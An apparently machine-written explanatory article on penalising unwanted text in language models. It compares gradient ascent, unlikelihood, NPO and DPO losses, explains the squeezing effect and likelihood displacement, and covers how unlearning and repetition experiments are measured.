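# Token-level and sequence-level training to stop language models saying things

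## Background on penalising text in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chat assistants are language models with further training. Their developers often want to stop them from producing certain text, such as insults, private phone numbers, the same sentence ten times over, or insecure code. One way to do this is to train the model a little more, with a penalty on examples of the unwanted text. Researchers call this token-level training when the penalty applies to individual tokens, and sequence-level training when it applies to a whole answer. Not all researchers use these terms the same way, which affects how their experiments should be interpreted.

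### From scores to probabilities

A language model predicts text in pieces called tokens, which in English are mostly words and sometimes parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model continues the opening "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary simplified to four words. The network gives each word a raw score called a logit, which is 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all four, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

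The probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one token's probability raises others. If the logit of "all" drops by one point, to 0.2, and the other logits stay the same, the probability of "all" falls to 0.23, while "the" rises to 0.46, "your" to 0.20 and "that" to 0.11. Any penalty on a token therefore also determines which text replaces it, even if it doesn't specify a replacement.

To write, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A word being suppressed disappears under greedy decoding as soon as another token becomes more probable, but under sampling it still appears occasionally until its probability is close to zero.

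The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the question and the tokens before it. Since every factor is below one, long answers have tiny probabilities, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

### How training moves the probabilities

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "all" came next in the example, the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model had given "all" a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11.

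The gradient of the loss measures how the loss would change with a small change to each of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how this affects the logits. The correct token's logit gets an upward push of one minus the token's probability, and every other token's logit gets a downward push equal to that token's probability. Here the logit for "all" gets an upward push of 0.56, while those for "the", "your" and "that" get downward pushes of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

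However, the logits can't be adjusted independently. The same parameters produce them for every context, so a training step that corrects one sentence shifts the probabilities of many others. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) examines how training a model on one response to a question changes its probability of giving a different response. Penalties rely on this spillover to suppress wordings that are missing from the training examples, but it can also make the model worse at producing text that nobody meant to penalise.

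Developers first train a language model on a large body of text (pretraining), then continue training it on a smaller, chosen dataset (fine-tuning). They apply nearly all the penalties discussed here during fine-tuning. A penalty trains the model to make unwanted text less likely, the reverse of the usual aim. Gradient ascent, for instance, lowers the log-probability of the unwanted text, and minimising the unlikelihood loss, −log(1−p), lowers the probability p of an unwanted token.

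Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, warn that a model tuned only for high scores on a small set of human preferences will typically forget what it learned in pretraining. The common safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, called the reference model, and to add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the two models' probabilities diverge. Some methods use the reference model more directly. For example, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and scores each answer by the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model.

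A further safeguard is the retain set used in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) strictly defines the forget set as the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set as the rest. It defines the ideal result as the model one would get by retraining on the retain set alone. In practice, researchers approximate this by minimising two terms together, one that removes the forget set's influence and one that preserves behaviour on the retain set.

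The strict definitions of unlearning fit a memorised phone number better than they fit rudeness, because nobody can identify the documents that made a model rude. For rudeness, the forget set is a collection of examples of the fault. The retain set, too, is usually a small sample of what the model should keep. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that this makes the choice of retain set decisive. Nobody can list everything a model should keep, so the examples the trainer lists determine where the boundary of what the model should lose lies.

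### Three meanings of granularity

Granularity is the size of the unit of text that the training signal applies to. The term covers three separate choices, which one short answer can show. Someone asks what is wrong with their bread, and the model answers, "The bread needs salt, you idiot, and more water." In this example, each word is one token, the commas don't count, and the model gave the words these probabilities.

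| The | bread | needs | salt | you | idiot | and | more | water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The product is 0.00005, or one in twenty thousand.

The trainer can penalise all nine tokens, only "you" and "idiot", or "idiot" alone. Penalising all nine requires only a judgement that the answer is bad, which is easy to collect, but it also makes the sound advice about salt less likely. Penalising only the phrase spares the advice, but a person or program has to find the phrase first. Even then, penalising "you" at that position also makes polite continuations less likely, such as "you could also let it rise longer".

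The trainer also has to choose whether to compute the penalty's strength for each token or for the whole answer. If all nine tokens are penalised, a token-level rule might penalise each in proportion to its own probability, so "bread", at 0.8, would get forty times the penalty of "you", at 0.02. A sequence-level rule starts from the probability of the whole answer, one in twenty thousand, perhaps compares it with the probability under the reference model, and applies a single weight to all nine tokens. Many sequence-level rules reduce this weight once the answer is improbable enough, even if it became improbable for the wrong reason. For example, if training cuts the probability of the opening "The" from 0.5 to 0.05, the whole answer becomes ten times less likely, but the insult is exactly as likely as before in any answer that gets as far as "salt".

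Whether to penalise individual tokens or the whole answer is a separate choice from how many positions to penalise. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so lowering it with a fixed strength is the same as lowering each token's log-probability with that strength. The unit makes a difference only when the strength depends on the answer's total log-probability. Weights can also follow some other principle. Peleg and colleagues give half of the total weight to the first token of an answer and spread the rest evenly, reasoning that a model that starts differently never reaches the later tokens.

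The bad text can come from a fixed dataset or from the model being trained. The sentence about bread, for example, may have been written by a person or another model, or the model in training may have just produced it, in which case researchers call it on-policy text. Ordinary training uses fixed text and a procedure called teacher forcing, in which the network receives the preceding words of that text at each position, even if it would have written different ones. A penalty on fixed text therefore acts after openings that the model might never produce. The dataset may penalise calling someone an idiot, for instance, while this model never does that and instead says "obviously" in a sneering way. On-policy text catches the faults the model actually has, but generating new text during training is slow.

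Welleck and colleagues use the names in this last sense. Their token-level objective penalises words while the model reads human text, and their sequence-level objective penalises words in continuations that the model has just written. Both apply the same formula to one token at a time, so "sequence-level" here does not mean one score for a whole answer. Some cases are mixed. For a control experiment, *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) builds the forget set from responses that the target model wrote under an instruction. The text is the model's own, but it may no longer match what the model would write as training changes it.

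### Measuring whether the fault is gone

The simplest measure is how often the fault occurs, such as the share of answers that contain an insult, as judged by human readers, a classifier or another language model. Some faults, such as repetition, can be counted directly. Welleck and colleagues define seq-rep-n as the share of n-word sequences in a text that duplicate earlier ones. "Very good very good very good" contains five two-word sequences but only two different ones, so its seq-rep-2 is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. They also measure how often the model's top prediction for the next token in a human-written text already appears among the preceding tokens.

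Many papers report ROUGE-L for memorised facts. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) computes it as the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. ROUGE-L compares words rather than meaning, and *Revisiting the Past* (2025) points out that a false answer can score high if its phrasing is similar to the reference, while a true answer can score low if it is phrased differently.

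Counting how often a model produces the penalised text on its training examples can be badly misleading. Training lowered the probability of certain tokens after certain contexts, and a test with the same questions measures those same probabilities. A reworded question is a different context, and its probabilities change only if the effect of training carries over through shared parameters. The bread model may no longer write "you idiot" after "salt" but still write "only a fool forgets salt". For this reason, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) splits both the forget set and the retain set into training and test parts. It notes that earlier work often used the entire sets for training.

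Peleg and colleagues test whether a model has forgotten facts about the Challenger disaster by asking about them in different ways. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question refers to "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle, and they leave this type out of training. Each question has fifteen variants, and different models write the training and test variants so that a shared style cannot help. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of its questions elicits it. If another phrasing still elicits the fact, they call the failure under-forgetting.

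The opposite failure is called over-forgetting, and a test that uses the training wording can miss it just as easily. A model that has lost every answer containing "Challenger" would score perfectly on the forget set. The evaluation therefore also includes questions about the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor, and about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. The Bolt question resembles a forget question only in form. *BLUR* (2025) combines a forget question and a retain question in one query, because a model can seem to perform well when the two are asked separately.

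### Measuring the damage

The usual check on fluency is perplexity, the inverse of a text's probability, adjusted for length. A text of n tokens with probability P has a perplexity of P raised to the power −1/n. A lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better. The bread answer has a perplexity of about 3, as if the model had chosen among three equally likely tokens at each step. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

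The meaning of a change in perplexity also depends on whose text is measured. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses a fixed outside text, Wikitext, on which a rise is a bad sign. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) divides the perplexity after training by the perplexity before. A ratio near one on retain text suggests intact fluency, while a rise on forget text is the intended result. *Decouple to Forget* measures the perplexity of the model's own answers. This version needs the most care, because a model stuck on one word can predict the next repetition very confidently and so get an excellent, low perplexity.

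Even on good outside text, perplexity is not enough to judge how well a model writes. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (Nguyen, 2021) gives the example of a story in which a girl takes the yacht to school. "Bus" is more likely and gives lower perplexity, but "yacht" may make the better story. Diversity is therefore measured separately, and *Unlearning Sycophancy* includes three measures of it. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number generated. Self-BLEU measures how similar the model's answers are to one another, so a lower score means more diversity. Mean token-level entropy averages how spread out the next-token probabilities are as the model writes. Random words would score as highly diverse on all three, so none of them measures quality.

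*RA²* (2026) measures outright collapse by the fraction of answers that are empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. Assessing quality more fully requires reading the answers. Welleck and colleagues showed people two continuations and asked which was more natural. More recent work mostly uses a language model as the judge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) has a judge compare the trained model's answers with the original's, on the reasoning that the two should differ only on the forget set. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) hides from the judge which model wrote which answer.

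Researchers usually measure general ability with MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas from medicine to law. The questions are on the web, so pretraining data may include some of them, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that this inflates scores. MMLU can also miss damage caused by penalties, because it can be scored from the probabilities of a few option letters, and a model may still rank those correctly when it can no longer write a decent paragraph.

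## How each loss changes the next-token probabilities

Most losses for suppressing text lower a token's log-probability. They differ in how strongly they lower it and in whether that strength depends on the token alone or on the whole answer. These two differences explain much of what goes wrong in experiments, including why penalizing one word can make an unrelated word more common.

### The same push at different strengths

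Suppose a model with a four-word vocabulary has read "The soup was" and gives "good" a probability of 0.60, "fine" 0.30, "cold" 0.09 and "vile" 0.01. A trainer wants to suppress one of these words. The basic step reverses the ordinary training update, so it lowers the target word's logit by one minus its probability and raises every other word's logit by that word's own probability. Each penalty multiplies all of these changes by a number called the coefficient.

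Under gradient ascent, the coefficient on the gradient of log p is 1, whatever the token's probability p. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, rewrite the gradient in terms of p, which introduces a factor of 1/p, so a token gets more weight as it becomes less likely. When they ran gradient ascent on a language model, this factor passed 10^17 after about thirty steps, and most of the weight was on tokens that the model had already stopped producing.

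Under the unlikelihood loss, −log(1−p), the coefficient is p/(1−p). This lowers the target's logit by p, whereas gradient ascent lowers it by 1−p, so unlikelihood pushes the target down harder when p is above one half and less hard when p is below it. In the token-level objective of Welleck and colleagues, the penalty is added to the ordinary loss on the correct next word, and that ordinary loss pushes every wrong word down. If the two terms have equal weight and the penalised word's probability exceeds one half, the penalty raises the other wrong words more than the ordinary loss lowers them, so every word except the penalised one gains.

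Wang and colleagues propose a different correction, confidence-weighted ascent, which multiplies the gradient ascent push by p^α, where p is the token's probability. With α at 0, this is ordinary gradient ascent, and larger values make the push fade sooner as p falls. They used an α of 5 or 7 to remove facts about invented authors. With α at 5, the push is multiplied by 0.59 when p is 0.9 and by only 0.03 when p is 0.5. A loss is saturated if its push fades as the token becomes improbable. Confidence-weighted ascent and unlikelihood are both saturated, but gradient ascent is not.

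The table shows the probabilities after one step of size one on the soup example.

| | good | fine | cold | vile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent on "vile" | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Unlikelihood on "vile" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent on "good" | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Unlikelihood on "good" | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

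Gradient ascent on "vile" lowers that word's probability by less than one percentage point but raises "good" by eight, mostly at the expense of the unpenalised words "fine" and "cold". Unlikelihood on "vile" changes almost nothing because its coefficient is only 0.0101. On "good" the coefficient is 1.5, so unlikelihood lowers the word's probability more than gradient ascent does, and most of the lost probability goes to "fine". Confidence-weighted ascent on "good" with α = 1 has a weaker effect, leaving "good" at 0.50, "fine" at 0.38, "cold" at 0.10 and "vile" at 0.01.

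All three losses push in the same direction, so small steps on one token in one context move the probabilities along the same path at different speeds. A saturated loss would do the same damage to "fine" and "cold" if it brought "vile" down as far, but that would take much longer. A hundred unit steps of unlikelihood bring "vile" to about 0.004, still higher than after a single step of gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues similarly describe their own weighting as a form of early stopping. The choice of coefficient matters more when many tokens compete for the same parameters, because it then determines which tokens the training works on.

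### One strength for a whole answer

DPO and NPO compute the coefficient from the probability of the entire answer. The DPO loss is

L_DPO = −E log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model. E is the average over the training pairs. The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1+e^−t) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive number β sets how sharply the loss responds as the trained model moves away from the reference.

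The margin, which is the quantity inside the sigmoid, measures how much more the trained model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. If a is the sigmoid of the margin, the coefficient is β(1−a). It multiplies an upward push on every token of the preferred answer and a downward push on every token of the rejected one. At the start the models are identical, so the margin is zero and the coefficient is β/2. As the margin grows, the coefficient shrinks for both answers, even if the margin grew only because the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one is as likely as before.

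Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, obtained NPO by deleting the preferred answer from this formula:

L_NPO = (2/β) E log( 1 + [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^β )

Now y is an answer to suppress, and the average runs over the forget set. The other symbols keep their meaning. The coefficient on every token of the answer is 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β), where π and π_ref are the probabilities of the whole answer. It starts at 1, like gradient ascent, and tends to 0 as the answer becomes much less likely than under the reference model. As β approaches zero the coefficient stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. (Zhang and colleagues also write DPO with an extra factor of 1/β in front, which changes the size of the steps and nothing else.)

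The fading coefficient matters because gradient ascent can lower the log-probability of the unwanted text, and with it the loss, without limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple logistic classifier with few examples to forget and little overlap between them, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a related proof by Garg and colleagues that gradient ascent drives values in the feedforward layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models, towards infinity.

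However, NPO weakens its penalty as the log-probability of the whole answer falls, so making the opening less likely can weaken the penalty on an insult whose probability hasn't changed. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of the bread answer by 10, entirely by making its first token, "The", less likely. With β at 0.1, the coefficient on all nine tokens is 2e^−1/(e^−1 + 1), or about 0.54. "Idiot" still has a probability of 0.5, but its penalty has nearly halved. The loss also keeps pushing "The" down at more than half strength, even though its probability is already close to zero.

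A larger β doesn't help. At 0.5, the value Wang and colleagues chose for NPO, the coefficient falls to about 0.013 and training on this answer nearly stops without removing the insult. They also tried a token-wise version, TNPO, which applies the same formula to each token's own probability. In the bread example, it would leave the coefficient on "idiot" at 1 and reduce only the one on "The".

Under NPO, the penalty also weakens sooner for long answers than for short ones, given the same change per token. If each token in a hundred-token answer falls to about 90% of its former probability, the answer loses about 10 in log-probability and gets the same weight of 0.54, although no single token has changed much.

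Training on accepted samples uses the ordinary loss, −log π(y|x), on an answer that passed the filter. This loss has no term for the bad answer, which loses probability only because the total must stay at one. The method can still work well when the two answers compete directly. In the soup example, one unit step towards "fine" gives probabilities of 0.32, 0.59, 0.08 and 0.01, so "good" falls further than it did under either penalty, but "vile" barely changes.

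The effect is messier for longer answers because similar answers depend on the same parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* tracked the probabilities of various answers while models trained on the preferred one. Rephrasings of the preferred answer became more likely at first, and less likely only once the model had nearly learned the example and training on it raised similar answers less. Scrambled versions of the same words became less likely from the start. A bad answer that closely resembles a preferred one may therefore become more likely for a while.

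### The squeezing effect

The result for "vile" in the table, where a penalty on an unlikely word raises the probability of the most likely one, is an example of the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) introduced the term to try to explain why running DPO for too long on a fixed dataset makes even the desired answers less likely.

It follows from the softmax in a few lines. Let the trainer apply gradient ascent with step size η to token k. Every other token i has its logit raised by ηp_i, so its new probability is

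p_i · e^(ηp_i) / S

where S is the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to one. A token gains if e^(ηp_i) is larger than S and loses if it is smaller. For small steps, this condition becomes

p_i > (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_V²) − p_k

where V is the size of the vocabulary. In the soup example the sum of squares is about 0.46. With "vile" as the target the threshold is 0.45, which "good" clears and the other words don't. With "good" as the target the threshold is negative, so all the other words gain.

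The sum of squares is an average of the probabilities in which each one is weighted by itself, so it can never exceed the largest of them. If the penalised token is the most likely one, the threshold is therefore never above zero, and every other token gains probability. If another token is the most likely, that token gains probability, and the tokens below the threshold lose probability along with the penalised one. The threshold rises as the penalised token becomes less likely and as the distribution becomes more peaked. For example, if the most likely token has probability 0.97, the sum of squares is at least 0.94, and penalising any very unlikely token lowers the probability of every token except the most likely one.

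Training to make one token less likely can raise the probability of the token that was already most likely, even though the loss doesn't directly call for this. A token becomes less likely when its own logit falls or when the softmax total over all tokens, S, rises. Raising the logit of an already likely token increases S most. In the example, S rises from 1 to 1.60, and "good" accounts for 0.49 of the 0.60 increase.

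This derivation treats the network's internal summary of the context as fixed and lets only the final layer learn. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* makes the same simplification and confirms the effect in a small logistic regression. Real models and real DPO updates are more complicated. When a preferred and a rejected token follow the same text, the pushes on all the other tokens cancel, and a single step produces no squeezing. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) raised this in *Unintentional Unalignment*, objecting that an analysis of one step can't account for what happens over a whole DPO run.

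The thesis argues that the preferred and rejected answers soon stop sharing a context. Once one answer has begun "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the upward and downward pushes apply to next-word predictions in different contexts. The thesis tests this with a toy model that has a 16-word vocabulary and predicts each word only from the one before. Training it on random preferred sequences alone flattened its next-word distributions. Adding random rejected sequences of the same length, with a downward push of the same size, made the distributions more peaked. Because the sequences were random, nothing in the text favoured the words that came to dominate.

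The thesis also reports tests on real language models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 5,000 examples from a dataset of human preferences, 500 of which were used to track the probabilities of various replies. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, switching to DPO at the same learning rate made the probabilities of nearly all the tracked replies fall much faster than before, even those of random strings of words that resembled neither answer in the preference pair.

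To find where the probability had gone, the thesis built an artificial sequence from the model's top choice at each position as it read the preferred answer. The probability of this sequence directly measures how much the top choices gained, and it rose steadily. The model would not necessarily write this sequence, since each word is chosen after the preferred text and not after the previous top choices. The rise is good evidence that the squeezing predicted for one softmax also occurs in whole models, at least in models of this size. Some of the models trained this way also fell into loops of thanking the user.

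If squeezing comes from penalising unlikely text, making the rejected answer more likely before the penalty should reduce squeezing. The thesis tested this by fine-tuning one model on both the preferred and the rejected answers and a baseline on only the preferred ones, then giving both the same DPO training. Before DPO, the model trained on both was slightly worse than the baseline, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. The probability of its most likely tokens also dropped when DPO began, as the explanation predicts. However, it had been trained on twice as many different answers as the baseline before DPO, which may account for part of its advantage.

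The same reasoning favours penalising on-policy text. An answer the model has just written is usually fairly likely, so penalising it causes only weak squeezing. An answer from a fixed dataset may have been improbable from the start, so penalising it could cause stronger squeezing.

DPO's coefficient should shrink once the model separates the two answers, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that it shrinks too slowly. When the sigmoid a is between 0.8 and 0.99, the rejected answer may already be very unlikely and still receive a harmful push. For models that describe images, they add a weight to the rejected answer alone, which goes to zero as the average log-probability of its tokens falls below a chosen floor. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, their method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, against 136.9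 for plain DPO and 136.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. The method also changed the first stage of training and relied mainly on the model's own rejected answers, but they attribute most of the gain to the weight, based on tests that removed one part at a time. Because the weight is still one number per answer, it applies equally to an opening that is already suppressed and an insult that training hasn't affected.

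In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) find signs of squeezing in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem and training rewards the correct ones and penalises the rest. They measured Pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right, which should suffer if the model keeps writing the same solution. On a set of competition problems, Pass@128 did not rise steadily with more training for any of the three amounts of training data they tried. They then alternated the usual training with a stage that raises the probability of some of the model's own earlier attempts, sampled with a preference for unlikely ones. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 63.3% on one benchmark, ten points above the standard method. The improvement fits the squeezing account, although training on more varied solutions might also help for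 other reasons.

### When the preferred answer also loses

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can decrease while both become less likely, provided the rejected answer's log-probability falls more. Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss decreases. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

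The simplest experiment ran DPO on a single prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected replies were one token each. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised "No" and "Never". When the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" also lost nearly all its probability, but the tokens that gained included harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

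When answers are one token long, penalising a token is the same as penalising an answer, so the choice between a token-level and a sequence-level loss does not cause the displacement here.

The soup calculation would never produce this result, since it lets each logit move independently. In a real model, a token's logit is the inner product of a hidden vector, which summarises the context, and the token's own vector, called its unembedding. Training moves the hidden vector towards the preferred token's unembedding and away from the rejected one's. This also shifts the logits of all the other tokens, according to how well their unembeddings line up with the direction of this movement.

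A made-up example shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose each token's unembedding has two numbers, the first for negation and the second for emphasis, so that "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−1, −1). Moving the hidden state one step in that direction changes the logit of "Never" by −3, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +1. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, as the loss requires, but "Yes" also becomes more likely. Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which pulls "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token gains less probability, or loses more, the more its unembedding resembles the rejected token's and the more the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two.

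For longer answers, similarity between hidden vectors matters as well. They measure it with a score called CHES:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the positions of the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. The angle brackets denote the inner product and the double bars a vector's length. They ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by this score, trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and found that preferred answers lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier researchers had suspected mattered, did not predict this loss, and two answers with quite different wording can still have similar hidden vectors.

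Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, but both models refused less often afterwards. One model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of the other, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Each model had written its own pairs of training answers, and because the models were already fairly cautious, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of pairs. Training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and compliant answers became more likely. Theory suggests on-policy rejected answers as a remedy for squeezing, but they did not prevent displacement in this experiment.

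Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusals above their starting level. Adding an ordinary loss on the preferred answer also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. The filtered run used far less data, which could explain why it did no damage but probably not why refusals rose.

### What to expect for fluency and rewordings

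If squeezing is the main cause of damage, fluency should suffer most when a loss keeps pushing down tokens that are already improbable, as gradient ascent always does. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small Llama model, after gradient ascent on facts about invented authors, answers a question about someone's parents by repeating the word "always". NPO should do better because its push fades. It should still do worse than a loss that fades token by token, because a few untouched tokens can keep NPO's coefficient high for the whole answer. DPO has the same weakness, and it can also make the answer it was meant to teach less likely.

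Saturated losses carry a different risk when applied to every token in an answer, because they push hardest on the most predictable tokens, which are often ordinary grammar. In the bread answer, they mainly lower the probability of the harmless word "bread" and hardly change that of "you", which opens the insult. These losses should preserve fluency best when the tokens at fault have already been identified. They should also work better on the model's own text than on a fixed dataset, because they barely penalize phrases that the model rarely writes.

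The gradients give less reason to expect that training will suppress rewordings. Penalizing a likely token moves most of its probability to the next most likely tokens, which in a well-trained model are often other ways to say the same thing, such as "fine" for "good". Li and colleagues asked a model trained with NPO which language one of the invented authors writes in. The original answer began with the author's name and said she writes her books in English. Its probability had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model now replied, "She mainly writes in English."

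They call this squeezing too, but here a likely answer has lost probability to its neighbours, whereas in the table the most likely option gained probability when an unlikely one was penalised. The change of opening is enough to explain it. Once the model starts with "She" instead of the name, training has not penalised "English" in that context, so only spillover through shared parameters can make the word less likely. A loss that fades early leaves less time for spillover, so the methods that harm fluency least may also be the least effective against rewordings.

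Li and colleagues propose to penalise the likely replacements too, in two ways. At the token level, they also penalise the model's top choices at each position of the original answer. At the sequence level, they sample whole answers that the model gives with high confidence and add them to the forget set. The token-level version can discourage "She" as an opening, but it still trains only on contexts taken from the original answer. Sampled answers supply the contexts that follow a new opening, so the sequence-level version should suppress more rewordings, but it requires generating text during training.

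## Repeated text and unlikelihood training

A language model that always picks the most probable next word tends to repeat itself. Welleck and colleagues gave one the start of a sentence listing the languages in a song. It alternated between Italian and Spanish for a while, then wrote "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. Across many such tests, 44% of the four-word sequences (4-grams) in the model's text had already appeared in the same continuation, compared with 0.6% in human text. Repetition is convenient for comparing penalties because a program can count it and find the tokens responsible. The 2019 experiments used small models by today's standards, but they give an unusually direct comparison between penalising text from a dataset and penalising text that the model has just written.

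### Dataset text and generated text

The token-level method trains the model on ordinary articles. At each position, it penalises every earlier word except the actual next word. After "The cat sat on the", with "mat" as the next word, it penalises "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". It needs no labelled data, but the model already gives most of these words a low probability, so the unlikelihood loss hardly affects them.

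For the sequence-level method, the model reads 50 words of an article and writes the next 100 by greedy decoding. A program then marks each token that belongs to a repeated n-gram, a run of n words that has appeared before, and training applies the unlikelihood loss to each marked token. The penalty still acts on one token at a time, but it now acts on text the model wrote, and the choice of tokens is more careful.

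Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They trained one version with the ordinary loss and another with the token-level penalty added, for up to 150,000 updates each. They then fine-tuned a copy of each for 1,500 updates. About half of these updates used the sequence-level penalty, and the rest used the loss from the first stage. The table gives the results on test articles, as reported in the September 2019 preprint of the paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020. "Wrong repeats" are positions in human text where the model's top prediction is incorrect and repeats an earlier word.

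| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy | Wrong repeats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.442 | 0.352 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 0.283 | 0.311 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 0.137 | 0.335 | 25.42 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.293 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.006 | | |

The token-level penalty did better on the task it trains, predicting the next word of a human text, and worse at preventing repetition in the model's own writing. This makes sense because Wikipedia articles almost never contain the same sentence three times in a row, so training on them doesn't include contexts where repetition leads to more repetition. Training with the sequence-level penalty does include them, and it cut repetition further in 1,500 updates without raising perplexity.

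However, the two methods also differ in which tokens they penalise. Another experiment, scored on validation articles, helps to separate the effect of that choice from the effect of the text's source. Welleck and colleagues penalised a random tenth of the tokens that the model had written, whether or not they were repeats. Repetition fell from 0.429 to 0.253, slightly lower than the token-level method's 0.274. Penalising only the repeated n-grams brought it down to 0.130. So using the model's own text helped even without targeting the repeats, and targeting them roughly halved the remaining repetition. But the random penalties still partly targeted repetition, because many tokens in such repetitive text belong to a loop and unlikelihood pushes hardest on the tokens that the model is most sure of.

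When Welleck and colleagues penalised 90% of the generated tokens, repetition under greedy decoding stayed at 0.434 and the number of different words in the continuations halved. The same model did improve under beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial continuations and returns the most probable one it finds. Welleck and colleagues do not explain this difference.

The main experiment has no control for the extra 1,500 updates, but a smaller one with the pretrained model GPT-2 does. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia reduced GPT-2's repetition only from 0.506 to 0.460, while fine-tuning with the sequence-level penalty reduced it to 0.042. Perplexity fell from 20.75 to 18.49 with the penalty and to 15.82 with ordinary fine-tuning, so it improved less than half as much with the penalty. Welleck and colleagues describe the penalty as maintaining the quality of the model's predictions,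 because perplexity still fell. The comparison slightly favors ordinary fine-tuning, because they chose its checkpoint for low perplexity.

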